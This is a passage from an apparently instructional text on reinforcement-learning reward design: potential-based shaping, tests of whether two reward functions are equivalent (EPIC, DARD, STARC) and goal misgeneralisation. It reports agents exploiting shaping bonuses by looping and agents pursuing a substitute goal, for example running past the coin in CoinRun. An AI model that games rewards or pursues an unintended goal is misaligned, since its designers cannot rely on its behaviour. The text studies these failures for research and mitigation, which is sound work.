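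Many bonuses used in practice don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by a language model and notes that they aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. Giving a bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which route is best. Suppose the chain has a side room next to s0, with a one-time bonus of 0.5 for visiting it. Visiting the room and then going to G is worth 0.5 + 0.729 = 1.229, compared with 0.9 for the direct route.

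### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem permits any potential, but some help more than others. If Φ(s) equals the best achievable value of each state, the value of every state under the shaped reward is 0. The agent then doesn't need to look ahead, because any mistake shows up as an immediate loss. Ng and his colleagues therefore suggest using an estimate of the true values as the potential.

They tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, there was no discounting, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. Away from the edges, the average reward is then −1 + 1 = 0 for heading towards the goal and −1 − 1 = −2 for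 heading away from it. Without shaping, both give −1, and the agent discovers the difference only after reaching the goal. They also tried half this potential, which makes the averages −0.5 and −1.5.

In a second experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag. If the designer estimates the whole task at 50 steps, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 per flag.

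Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some learners, adding shaping rewards based on a potential Φ is exactly equivalent to changing the initial value estimates. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compares one learner that receives shaping rewards with another that doesn't, but has Φ(s) added to its initial estimates for every action in each state s.

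In the chain, suppose the first learner's estimates all start at zero, and both learners correct half the error each time. On the move from s0 to s1, the first learner's error is 0.45, which is the shaping reward. The second learner's error is the same, because its estimate for s1 starts at 0.5, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the move to G, the first learner's error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its estimate for s1 rises from 0 to 0.25. The second learner's estimate was 0.5 and its reward is 1, so its error is also 0.5 and its estimate rises to 0.75. The two estimates for s1 still differ by exactly Φ(s1), and the same algebra shows that this difference stays the same after any sequence of moves.

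The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of the greedy rule, with or without occasional random moves, and of the Boltzmann rule. The result extends to related methods such as Sarsa, but it requires a table with an entry for each state and action, so a neural network that estimates values has no direct equivalent of the second learner's starting point.

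A potential can therefore slow learning as easily as speed it up, because initial estimates matter greatly when the only reward is at a distant goal. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that the time needed to find the goal in such tasks can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates are too high and the environment has no randomness, because the agent lowers its estimates for what it has tried and so keeps trying something new.

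### The same optimal policy, learned at different speeds

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared two potentials on a 9 × 9 grid using PPO, a common method for training a neural network to choose actions. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separated the start from the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent saw only a small square of the grid around it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest safe path.

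The agent learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line potential or no shaping, whether it saw a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 square. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because each condition had only ten runs and the largest p value after correction for multiple tests was 0.0499, barely below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

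Early in training, the agents with the straight-line potential died in the lava more than twice as often. The rule about terminal states helps explain this. Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but lava is also a terminal state, so its potential must be 0 too. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying still isn't worthwhile, because the shaping rewards over a whole episode have the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. But an agent that hasn't found the goal yet can learn only from the shaping rewards.

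Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that rewarded increases in potential but did not penalise decreases. Under this bonus, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares yields about 2.0 in total, while reaching the goal never yields more than 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

In a task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view also moved in loops and never learned. One possible cause is that an agent receives a small positive reward, (γ − 1)Φ(s), for standing still where the potential is negative. At the starting distance this is 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the 324 steps before the time limit. After discounting, the total is about 0.96, slightly less than the shaping reward of 1 from an episode that reaches the goal. Over a whole episode, then, standing still has no advantage, but PPO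 learns from shorter stretches. Adding 1 to every potential except those of terminal states penalizes standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this and the loops remained, so something else must also contribute.

Other results are mixed too. *RECREG* (2026) trains agents under safety rules, with potentials based on how many steps remain in an automaton that tracks the rule. In one grid task, an automatic version of potential shaping made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

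### Potentials that depend on more than the state

The proof still works if the potential changes over time, as long as each value that goes in with a plus sign comes out again with a minus sign. The shaping reward at step t is then

γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential that comes from a model of images and text during training. But it matters which value of the potential the program subtracts. If the potential of s1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 just after the agent arrives, and the program subtracts the new value when it leaves, the visit leaves the agent 0.27 worse off. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of changing rewards and finds it unresolved how their speed of change relates to the learner's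 stability.

*PGPO* (2026) uses the same formula for agents that carry out tasks over many turns. It estimates each state's potential from a group of runs that passed through that state, then uses the change in potential to assign credit to each step. The paper cites the theorem only for fixed potentials, so the theorem motivates the method but does not provide a guarantee for potentials estimated from data.

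The potential can also depend on the whole history so far, and the terms cancel in the same way. But then an agent that sees only the current state can't predict its shaping rewards, because the same move may bring different rewards. Ng and his colleagues avoided this in the flag task by including the flags collected so far in the state.

Potentials that depend on the action are riskier because the term left at the end, −Φ(s₀, a₀), depends on the agent's first action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, with potentials 0.5 and 0. Their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent picks the wrong one unless it adds the potentials back before choosing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method meant to turn any bonus into a time-varying potential of this kind. Later work found that the conversion could change the optimal policy.

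The problem comes up often with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. One solution is to reduce the bonus to zero by the end of training. Another is to give the bonus during an episode and subtract it on the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 on the first step of a three-step episode requires a penalty of 0.5/0.81 ≈ 0.62. In a 100-step episode, the penalty would be about 17,000. The optimal policy stays the same, but few learning algorithms would work well with a penalty that large.

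With several agents, the designer can give each one its own potential. If the others keep their policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so shaping doesn't change its best replies. The Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone, therefore stay the same. But a game can have more than one equilibrium, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn. Two couriers on a narrow road avoid a crash if both keep left or both keep right, and a higher potential on the left makes them more likely to try that side first and stay there. If the road is smoother on the right, shaping can leave both worse off.

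## Testing whether two reward functions are equivalent

Potential shaping turns one reward function into an equivalent one. Often, though, someone already has two reward functions, such as one written by an engineer and one learned from human judgements, and wants to know whether they are equivalent. In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, a computer can determine this for most definitions of equivalence.

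### Comparing the best actions

Testing for optimal-policy equivalence means solving both problems. The best achievable value of each action satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γ max Q(S', b)]

where S' is the random next state and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. A program can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls below 0.003 per cent of its original size after 100 rounds. The program then lists the actions with the highest Q in each state. If the two lists match in every state, the reward functions have the same optimal policies in the strict sense, which includes states that the agent never visits. For the looser definition, it is enough to compare the states that an agent can reach by taking only best actions.

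In the three-state chain from the last section, the only choice is at s1. Under the original reward, going on to G is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.81. A bonus of 0.2 for each move from s0 to s1 raises the value of turning back to 0.99, so going on is still best. A bonus of 0.5 raises it to 2.37, so turning back becomes best. Precision matters because, with the 0.2 bonus, an error of 0.01 would be enough to create a false tie.

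Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward functions that pass this test. They call R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is some function Ψ of states such that

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a

with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁. Ψ is then the best achievable value of each state under R₂. The definition also works as a recipe. One can choose any numbers for Ψ, give each best action the average reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything less. For the courier, setting Ψ to 3 at the junction and 0 in the towns means that X must pay 3, while Y and Z can pay any amount below 3. Goals A, C and D all fit, but so does a goal with rewards of 3, −1,000 and 2.99.

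### Comparing the whole policy order

Policy-order equivalence is stricter but easier to test, because the test doesn't require finding an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues left open which changes to a reward function preserve the policy order, and Skalse and Abate later identified them. If the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S'-redistribution.

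S'-redistribution, which turned the courier's goal A into goal F, is any change that keeps the average reward of every action in every state:

E[R₂(s, a, S')] = E[R₁(s, a, S')]

S'-redistribution also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, because these have probability zero and don't affect the average.

The test brings each reward function to a standard form in which none of these changes matter. First, remove any states the agent can't reach. Then choose a policy, such as picking actions uniformly at random, and use it for both reward functions. Its value V(s) in each state comes from a set of linear equations. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start:

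Adv(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

Averaging over next states removes the effect of S'-redistribution. Potential shaping lowers both the action value and the state value by Φ(s), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other to get the advantage. Only scale remains, and we can remove it by dividing all the advantages by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. Two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when their scaled advantages are equal. If a reward function's advantages are all zero, every policy scores the same, and it is equivalent only to other reward functions whose advantages are all zero. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call the unscaled form Value-Adjusted Levelling and prove that the advantages can be computed for any fixed policy.

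A courier who picks roads at random earns (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 5/3 on average under goal A, so the advantages of the three roads are 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3.

| Goal | Advantages of X, Y, Z | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4/3, 1/3, −5/3 | 0.62, 0.15, −0.77 |
| B | 8/3, 2/3, −10/3 | 0.62, 0.15, −0.77 |
| C | 5/3, −1/3, −4/3 | 0.77, −0.15, −0.62 |
| D | 4/3, −5/3, 1/3 | 0.62, −0.77, 0.15 |
| E | 4/3, 1/3, −5/3 | 0.62, 0.15, −0.77 |

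B's advantages are double A's, and E's are the same as A's. No positive multiple turns A's advantages into C's or D's, because Y is better than average under A but worse than average under C and D.

In the chain, under a policy that goes on or turns back at s1 with equal probability, going on has an advantage of 0.160 under the original reward and 0.0084 with the bonus of 0.2. Turning back has the same advantages with a minus sign. The bonus therefore leaves the entire policy order unchanged, although it isn't potential shaping. This is because the reward with the bonus equals 1/19 of the original reward plus potential shaping, with potentials of −20/19 at s0 and −18/19 at s1.

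This goal is equivalent to the original but much weaker. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 continues from s1 about 87 per cent of the time under the original reward, but only about 52 per cent of the time with the bonus. A test for equal Boltzmann behaviour therefore has to compare the advantages before rescaling them.

### Tests for other notions

Skalse and colleagues work out similar results for many other things computed from a reward function. In the table, a transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if the agent can't get to it from any starting state. The results for the policy order come from Skalse and Abate.

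| What has to stay the same | Changes of reward that preserve it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function, for the optimal policy or any fixed one | S'-redistribution | Average reward of each action |
| Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | S'-redistribution, potential shaping | Advantages |
| Policy order | S'-redistribution, potential shaping, positive multiples | Rescaled advantages |
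| Set of optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations | Best actions in each state |
| Return of every complete trajectory | Shaping with potential 0 in all starting states, any change to unreachable transitions | Rewards, after solving for the potential |
| Preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, positive multiples, any change to unreachable transitions | Rewards, after solving for the potential and the multiple |

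The last row applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to trajectories, with the return as the utility function. Testing it means looking for a positive number c and a potential Φ that satisfy

R₂(s, a, s') = c R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every reachable transition. These equations are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can solve them or find that no solution exists. The potential has to be equal in all starting states because shaping changes the return of a trajectory by −Φ(s₀). If a courier's trips can start from either of two depots, a higher potential at one depot makes every trip from there look worse than before. That alters comparisons between trips from different depots, but not the policy order.

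The last two rows omit S'-redistribution because a trajectory includes the actual next states. For the same reason, comparisons of finished trips distinguish goal A from goal F.

### Why errors carry information

People often supply data for reward learning by comparing two fragments of behaviour. In the Boltzmann model of their mistakes, the probability that someone prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 is

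P = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(G₂ − G₁)

so with enough repetitions, and a known β, the frequency of each answer gives the exact difference between the returns. Under goal A with β = 1, a person prefers a trip to X over a trip to Y about 73 per cent of the time. Under goal C, it is about 88 per cent. Somebody who never makes a mistake prefers X every time under both goals, so the answers reveal only that X is better.

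Skalse and colleagues prove that if the comparisons can include an empty fragment, which has a return of 0, then noisy answers determine the reward function except on impossible transitions. Such comparisons are the most informative data source they study.

For noiseless comparisons of fragments, they can only give bounds on which changes to the rewards preserve the answers. Multiplying every reward by a positive number always does. Apart from changes to impossible transitions, any change that preserves the answers must keep the rewards of single transitions in the same order and keep zero at zero. Keeping zero at zero rules out goal E, because a trip to Z is worth the same as no trip under A but more than no trip under E. How much more can be learned from the answers depends on the environment. The courier's fragments never contain more than one step, so A and C give the same answers. In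 an environment with longer fragments, a person might compare one large reward with two smaller ones, and the answer would give some information about their relative sizes.

Noiseless comparisons of fragments may therefore not be enough even to find an optimal policy. For example, goals A and C lead to different choices between Y and a coin toss between X and Z, but noiseless comparisons of trips can't distinguish the two goals.

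The advantage of noisy answers is partly theoretical. If two returns differ by 10 and β = 1, the person picks the worse fragment about once in 22,000 comparisons. A realistic data set would contain no such mistakes, so we could infer from it that the difference is large, but not how large.

### From a yes or no to a distance

Learned reward functions almost never match the intended one exactly, so the exact tests will usually find a difference, however small. A common alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward function and score it with the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward function can fail this test because the training algorithm didn't optimise it properly, and a bad one can pass because its errors don't affect the best policy in the test environment. The paper's example is a user who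 prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The courier's goals A and D differ in the same way.

They proposed comparing the reward functions directly with a distance they called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first changes each reward function into a form that doesn't depend on potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

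Here S and S' are states and A is an action, drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. The formula uses the average reward for leaving a state as a measure of that state's potential, in order to cancel the shaping.

The chain shows how this works. Suppose the reward consists only of shaping, with Φ(s1) = 0.5 and the other potentials at 0, and all three states are equally likely in the draws. The move from s0 to s1 earns 0.45. The average reward for leaving s1 is −0.35, for leaving s0 it is 0.15, and over all states it is about −0.017. The formula gives

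0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.35) − 0.15 − 0.9 × (−0.017) = 0

as it should for a reward that contains nothing but shaping.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two transformed reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation. EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality. If the true reward function is hard to evaluate, researchers can therefore build an easier substitute within a distance of 0.05 and compare many learned reward functions with it, and each result will be off by at most 0.05.

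Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. The loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, and K measures how badly the sample underrepresents transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, including those of environments nobody has tested. But it can be extremely loose. With a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a 9 × 9 grid with four actions this is 26,244, and at γ = 0.99 the bound becomes about 42 million times the size of the reward function times the distance. Leaving implausible transitions out of the sample makes K smaller.

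### Impossible transitions

In the chain, EPIC needs a reward for jumping straight from s0 to G, which the agent can't do. A formula can supply a number for this jump, but a learned reward function may never have been trained on anything like it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No such move appears in the training data, so the learned reward for it is probably arbitrary and can distort the EPIC distance.

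Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Now S' is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one that it could reach from s'. Shaping cancels as before. The environment can produce most of the transitions in the formula, but the last term pairs two states reached from different places, and the agent may not be able to move from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in simulations of a robotic arm and of several agents navigating. DARD was much better than earlier methods at predicting how well the policies resulting from learned reward functions would perform. The researchers didn't prove any bound on the loss.

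### Counterexamples to EPIC and DARD

Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues found problems with both distances. EPIC ignores differences due to potential shaping and scale but not those due to S'-redistribution, so a large difference that doesn't affect behaviour can hide a small one that does.

For example, on the courier's forked road, suppose we add 100 to the reward in Y-north and subtract 100 from the reward in Y-south, both for goal A and for its exact opposite, whose rewards are −3, −2 and 0.

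| | X | Y-north | Y-south | Z | Average for the road to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 3 | 102 | −98 | 0 | 2 |
| Second goal | −3 | 98 | −102 | 0 | −2 |

With even odds at the fork, the two goals rank all policies in opposite orders, so an agent that optimises one does as badly as possible on the other. But the rewards of about 100 dominate the correlation. If all combinations of state, road and next state have equal weight, γ is 0.9 and every other reward is 0, the EPIC distance is only about 0.03. Larger additions bring the distance arbitrarily close to zero.

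This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, which grows with the size of the rewards. The rewards here are large, while the best and worst policies are only 3 apart. The small distance also isn't unreasonable for someone who doesn't know the odds at the fork, because if the road always led to Y-north, both goals would send the courier there.

Two goals can also have a positive EPIC distance even though they agree in every environment. Suppose an agent earns rewards only by pressing a button, which turns on either a green or a red light. One goal gives a reward of 1 for green and 0.1 for red, and the other swaps these values. Whatever the odds of each light, pressing the button as often and as early as possible is best under both goals, so they rank all policies the same way. Their EPIC distance is still positive because no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other.

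The counterexample to DARD is a cycle of three states where the agent's actions don't affect the next state. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible transition but reward different actions on impossible ones. All policies score 0 under both, yet the DARD distance is positive because its last term includes some impossible transitions. It is also unclear whether two reward functions with the same DARD form always rank policies in the same order. The DARD transformation does more than add potential shaping, and applying it a second time can change the result.

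### A distance that tracks lost return

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose distances called STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison), which build on the exact test for policy order. A STARC metric puts both reward functions in a standard form, such as the advantages, rescales them and measures the distance between the results. The distance is therefore 0 exactly when the two reward functions order policies the same way.

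The standard form is also much smaller than the original reward function. A reward function for the 9 × 9 grid has 26,244 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but its standard form has only 81 × 3 = 243 independent numbers.

A STARC metric comes with two guarantees about the worst possible loss. Suppose somebody replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ scores at least as well under R₂. For some constant U that doesn't depend on the reward functions,

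J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where max J₁ and min J₁ are the scores of the best and worst policies under R₁. A small distance therefore means that the loss is a small share of what is at stake. Conversely, there is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least L times the same quantity, for another constant L above 0. A large distance therefore always comes with some costly replacement. EPIC lacks both guarantees when the loss is measured in this way.

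The courier's goals show how the distance compares with the worst loss.

| Goal compared with A | STARC distance | Worst loss under A, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| B or E | 0 | 0% |
| Rewards of 3, 1.99, 0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| C | 0.38 | 33% |
| D | 1.31 | 89% |
| Opposite of A | 2 | 100% |

For goal C, the worst replacement is to give up a guaranteed trip to Y for a gamble with a 1/3 chance of X and a 2/3 chance of Z. Both options are worth 1 under C, but under A the trip is worth 2 and the gamble is worth 1. The loss under A is therefore 1, which is a third of A's range of 3.

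An optimal courier drives to X under goals A, C and D, so he would lose nothing if his goal changed from A to D. But STARC metrics take the worst case over all pairs of policies, including ones that no competent agent would choose. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strong and suggest looking for more permissive ones.

They also prove that any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. But the constants depend on the environment and could be far apart, so one STARC metric may be a much better guide than another in practice. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on the loss in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies score the same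 and the loss is always 0. STARC metrics avoid this objection by using the transition probabilities of a particular environment, so in this example they give a distance of 0 between any two such reward functions.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the return an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that measured size and distance in the same way. Changing that measure to the sum of absolute differences raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of measures mattered much more for EPIC's standard form, where one combination lowered the correlation to 0.052. These results favour STARC, but random reward functions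 may not resemble learned ones, and EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) compares reward functions directly when transitions are sparse, and it still requires reward functions that differ only by potential shaping to count as equivalent.

### Unknown or very large environments

Even without knowing the transition probabilities, one can check whether two reward functions given as tables differ only by potential shaping and a positive multiple. This requires solving the same linear equations as for lotteries, but for every conceivable transition and with no condition on the starting states. If a solution exists, policies have the same ranking under both goals in every environment with those states, actions and γ. Otherwise, the goals may still be equivalent, as the two goals for the button are.

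Knowing the probabilities is unnecessary when the agent can act in the environment or a simulation of it. Computing the advantages requires only samples of what happens after each action and the value of one fixed policy, which a neural network can learn to estimate. The same method works with infinitely many states, although the proofs of STARC's guarantees assume a finite number. Finding the optimal policies is much harder at this scale, because training may fail and there is usually no way to check that a policy is optimal.

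Sampling can't establish that two reward functions are exactly equivalent, since they may differ on a transition that the sample missed. Estimation errors also make equivalent reward functions look different. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tried their method on Reacher, a simulation with continuous movement in which the agent has to reach a target. They compared the standard reward function with four others.

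| Compared with the standard reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| A second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The opposite reward | 1.71 |

The true distance in the first row is 0, but the estimate is much too high because the calculation adds up the sizes of all differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. The four estimates are still in the expected order, so they can help choose the closest of several candidates. But an estimate of 0.90 for a single pair wouldn't show whether the two goals were equivalent or substantially different.

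## Goals that agree in one environment and part in another

While the road to X is open, the courier drives there under both goal A and goal D. If roadworks close it, he drives to Y under goal A, because Y is worth 2 and Z is worth 0. Under goal D those values are swapped, so he drives to Z.

A claim that two goals are equivalent is therefore incomplete until it specifies the environments. For a set M of environments with the same states and actions, we can define

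R₁ and R₂ are equivalent over M if and only if they have the same optimal policies in every environment in M

Adding an environment to M can split a group of equivalent goals but can never merge two groups. For example, the courier's five goals split into more groups as we add environments one at a time.

| Environments in the set | Groups of equivalent goals |
|---|---|
| All three roads open | A, B, C, D, E |
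| Also: road to X closed | A, B, C, E / D |
| Also: a choice between Y and a fair coin toss between X and Z | A, B, E / C / D |
| Also: a longer road to Z, with two paid steps | A, B / E / C / D |

Goal E gives a reward of 5 on each step of the longer road, for a discounted total of 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 at γ = 0.9. This is more than the 8 at X, so a courier with goal E drives to Z, while one with goal A still drives to X.

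A and B produce the same behaviour in every environment, because doubling every reward doubles the score of every policy. Potential shaping also preserves behaviour in every environment if γ stays the same and terminal states have a potential of 0. Most other changes to a reward function preserve behaviour only in some environments.

### When only the odds change

Two goals that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, even if no option is removed and only the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for data that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged, such as an optimal policy or the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities in the environment the data come from, and τ₂ those in the environment where the learned reward function will be used. For any function L(s,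 a), there is a reward function R₂ that fits the data perfectly and gives an average reward of exactly L(s, a) under τ₂ for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between τ₁ and τ₂.

The proof needs two equations for each such action:

Σ τ₁(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = Σ τ₁(s' | s, a) R₁(s, a, s')

Σ τ₂(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = L(s, a)

The first equation ensures that R₂ fits the data as well as the true reward R₁ does. The second sets R₂'s average in the new environment. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

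The forked road to Y leads to Y-north or Y-south with equal odds and has an average reward of 2 under goal A. Suppose the odds shift to three in four for Y-north, and we want the road's average reward to be 10 at the new odds. Rewards of 18 in Y-north and −14 in Y-south work, since 13.5 − 3.5 = 10. They also fit the courier's past choices, because they average 2 at the old odds. Rewards of −22 and 26 fit the same choices but average −10 at the new odds.

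A smaller shift requires more extreme rewards. If the odds become 51 to 49, the rewards have to be 402 and −398 to make the road worth 10. The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, but a designer may know one. If no reward is larger than 10 in either direction, this shift can raise the road's average only from 2 to 2.16. A small change in the odds is therefore much less worrying when the rewards have a known limit.

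Comparisons between finished trips avoid the problem at the fork, but they don't help with transitions that never occurred. If a new branch opens to Y-west, comparing earlier trips gives no information about the reward there.

Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem applies only when rewards can vary with the next state. If rewards are restricted to depend only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution cannot change them. For the courier, this restriction assumes that his pay depends on which road he takes and not on where it leads.

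Even then, the ambiguity can return one step later. Suppose he gets a reward of 2 for taking the road to Y and then has to unload, the only action available in either part of Y. Under one goal, the reward for unloading is 0. Under another, it is −10 in Y-north and 10 in Y-south. If he is equally likely to end up in either part, the road is worth 2 under both goals, and he behaves the same way. If the chance of Y-north is three in four, the road is still worth 2 under the first goal but 2 + 0.9 × (−7.5 + 2.5) = −2.5 under the second, so under the second goal he would drive to Z if the road to X were closed.

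### The coin at the end of the level

In these examples, an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour. A similar ambiguity can arise when a designer knows the goal exactly and trains an agent on it. If pursuing a second goal would have earned the same rewards throughout training, those rewards do not favour the intended goal over the second.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching the coin ended the episode. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the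 obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" give the same return for every possible trajectory. This is a much stricter condition than having the same optimal policy. It holds because the only transitions that separate the two goals, such as touching a coin halfway through a level, are impossible in those levels.

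Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect substitute for the intended one. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the failure there was not misspecification.

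The agent paid little attention to the coin, though it often hit it by accident while running to the right. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that chose randomly among moves to the right. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

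Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. The incentive to do so was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits a randomly placed one 59 per cent of the time, ignoring it reduces the total reward by 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 per cent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents also learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level.

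Adding training cases that distinguish the goals doesn't always work so well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere in testing, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. The goal an agent learns therefore depends on more than whether the training rewards can distinguish the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that involve simpler features or offer more frequent rewards.

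In their game of keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered chests by two to one, and the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return.

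Sometimes neither goal is obviously mistaken. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training rewards fit both goals, so this is misgeneralisation only if the designer meant "line" and not "yellow thing".

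*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a substitute and those that don't. It proposes training for minimax regret, which means minimising the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible return. This gives rare levels more weight, because an agent that misses the coin in 2 per cent of levels loses little on average but loses the entire reward in each of those levels. The method helps only if the training set contains distinguishing levels or a program can generate them. The researchers also checked that low-scoring agents were pursuing the substitute goal and hadn't become incompetent.

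*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal an agent will pursue. It trains agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and measures how often they choose each object when both are present.

### Honest answers and accepted answers

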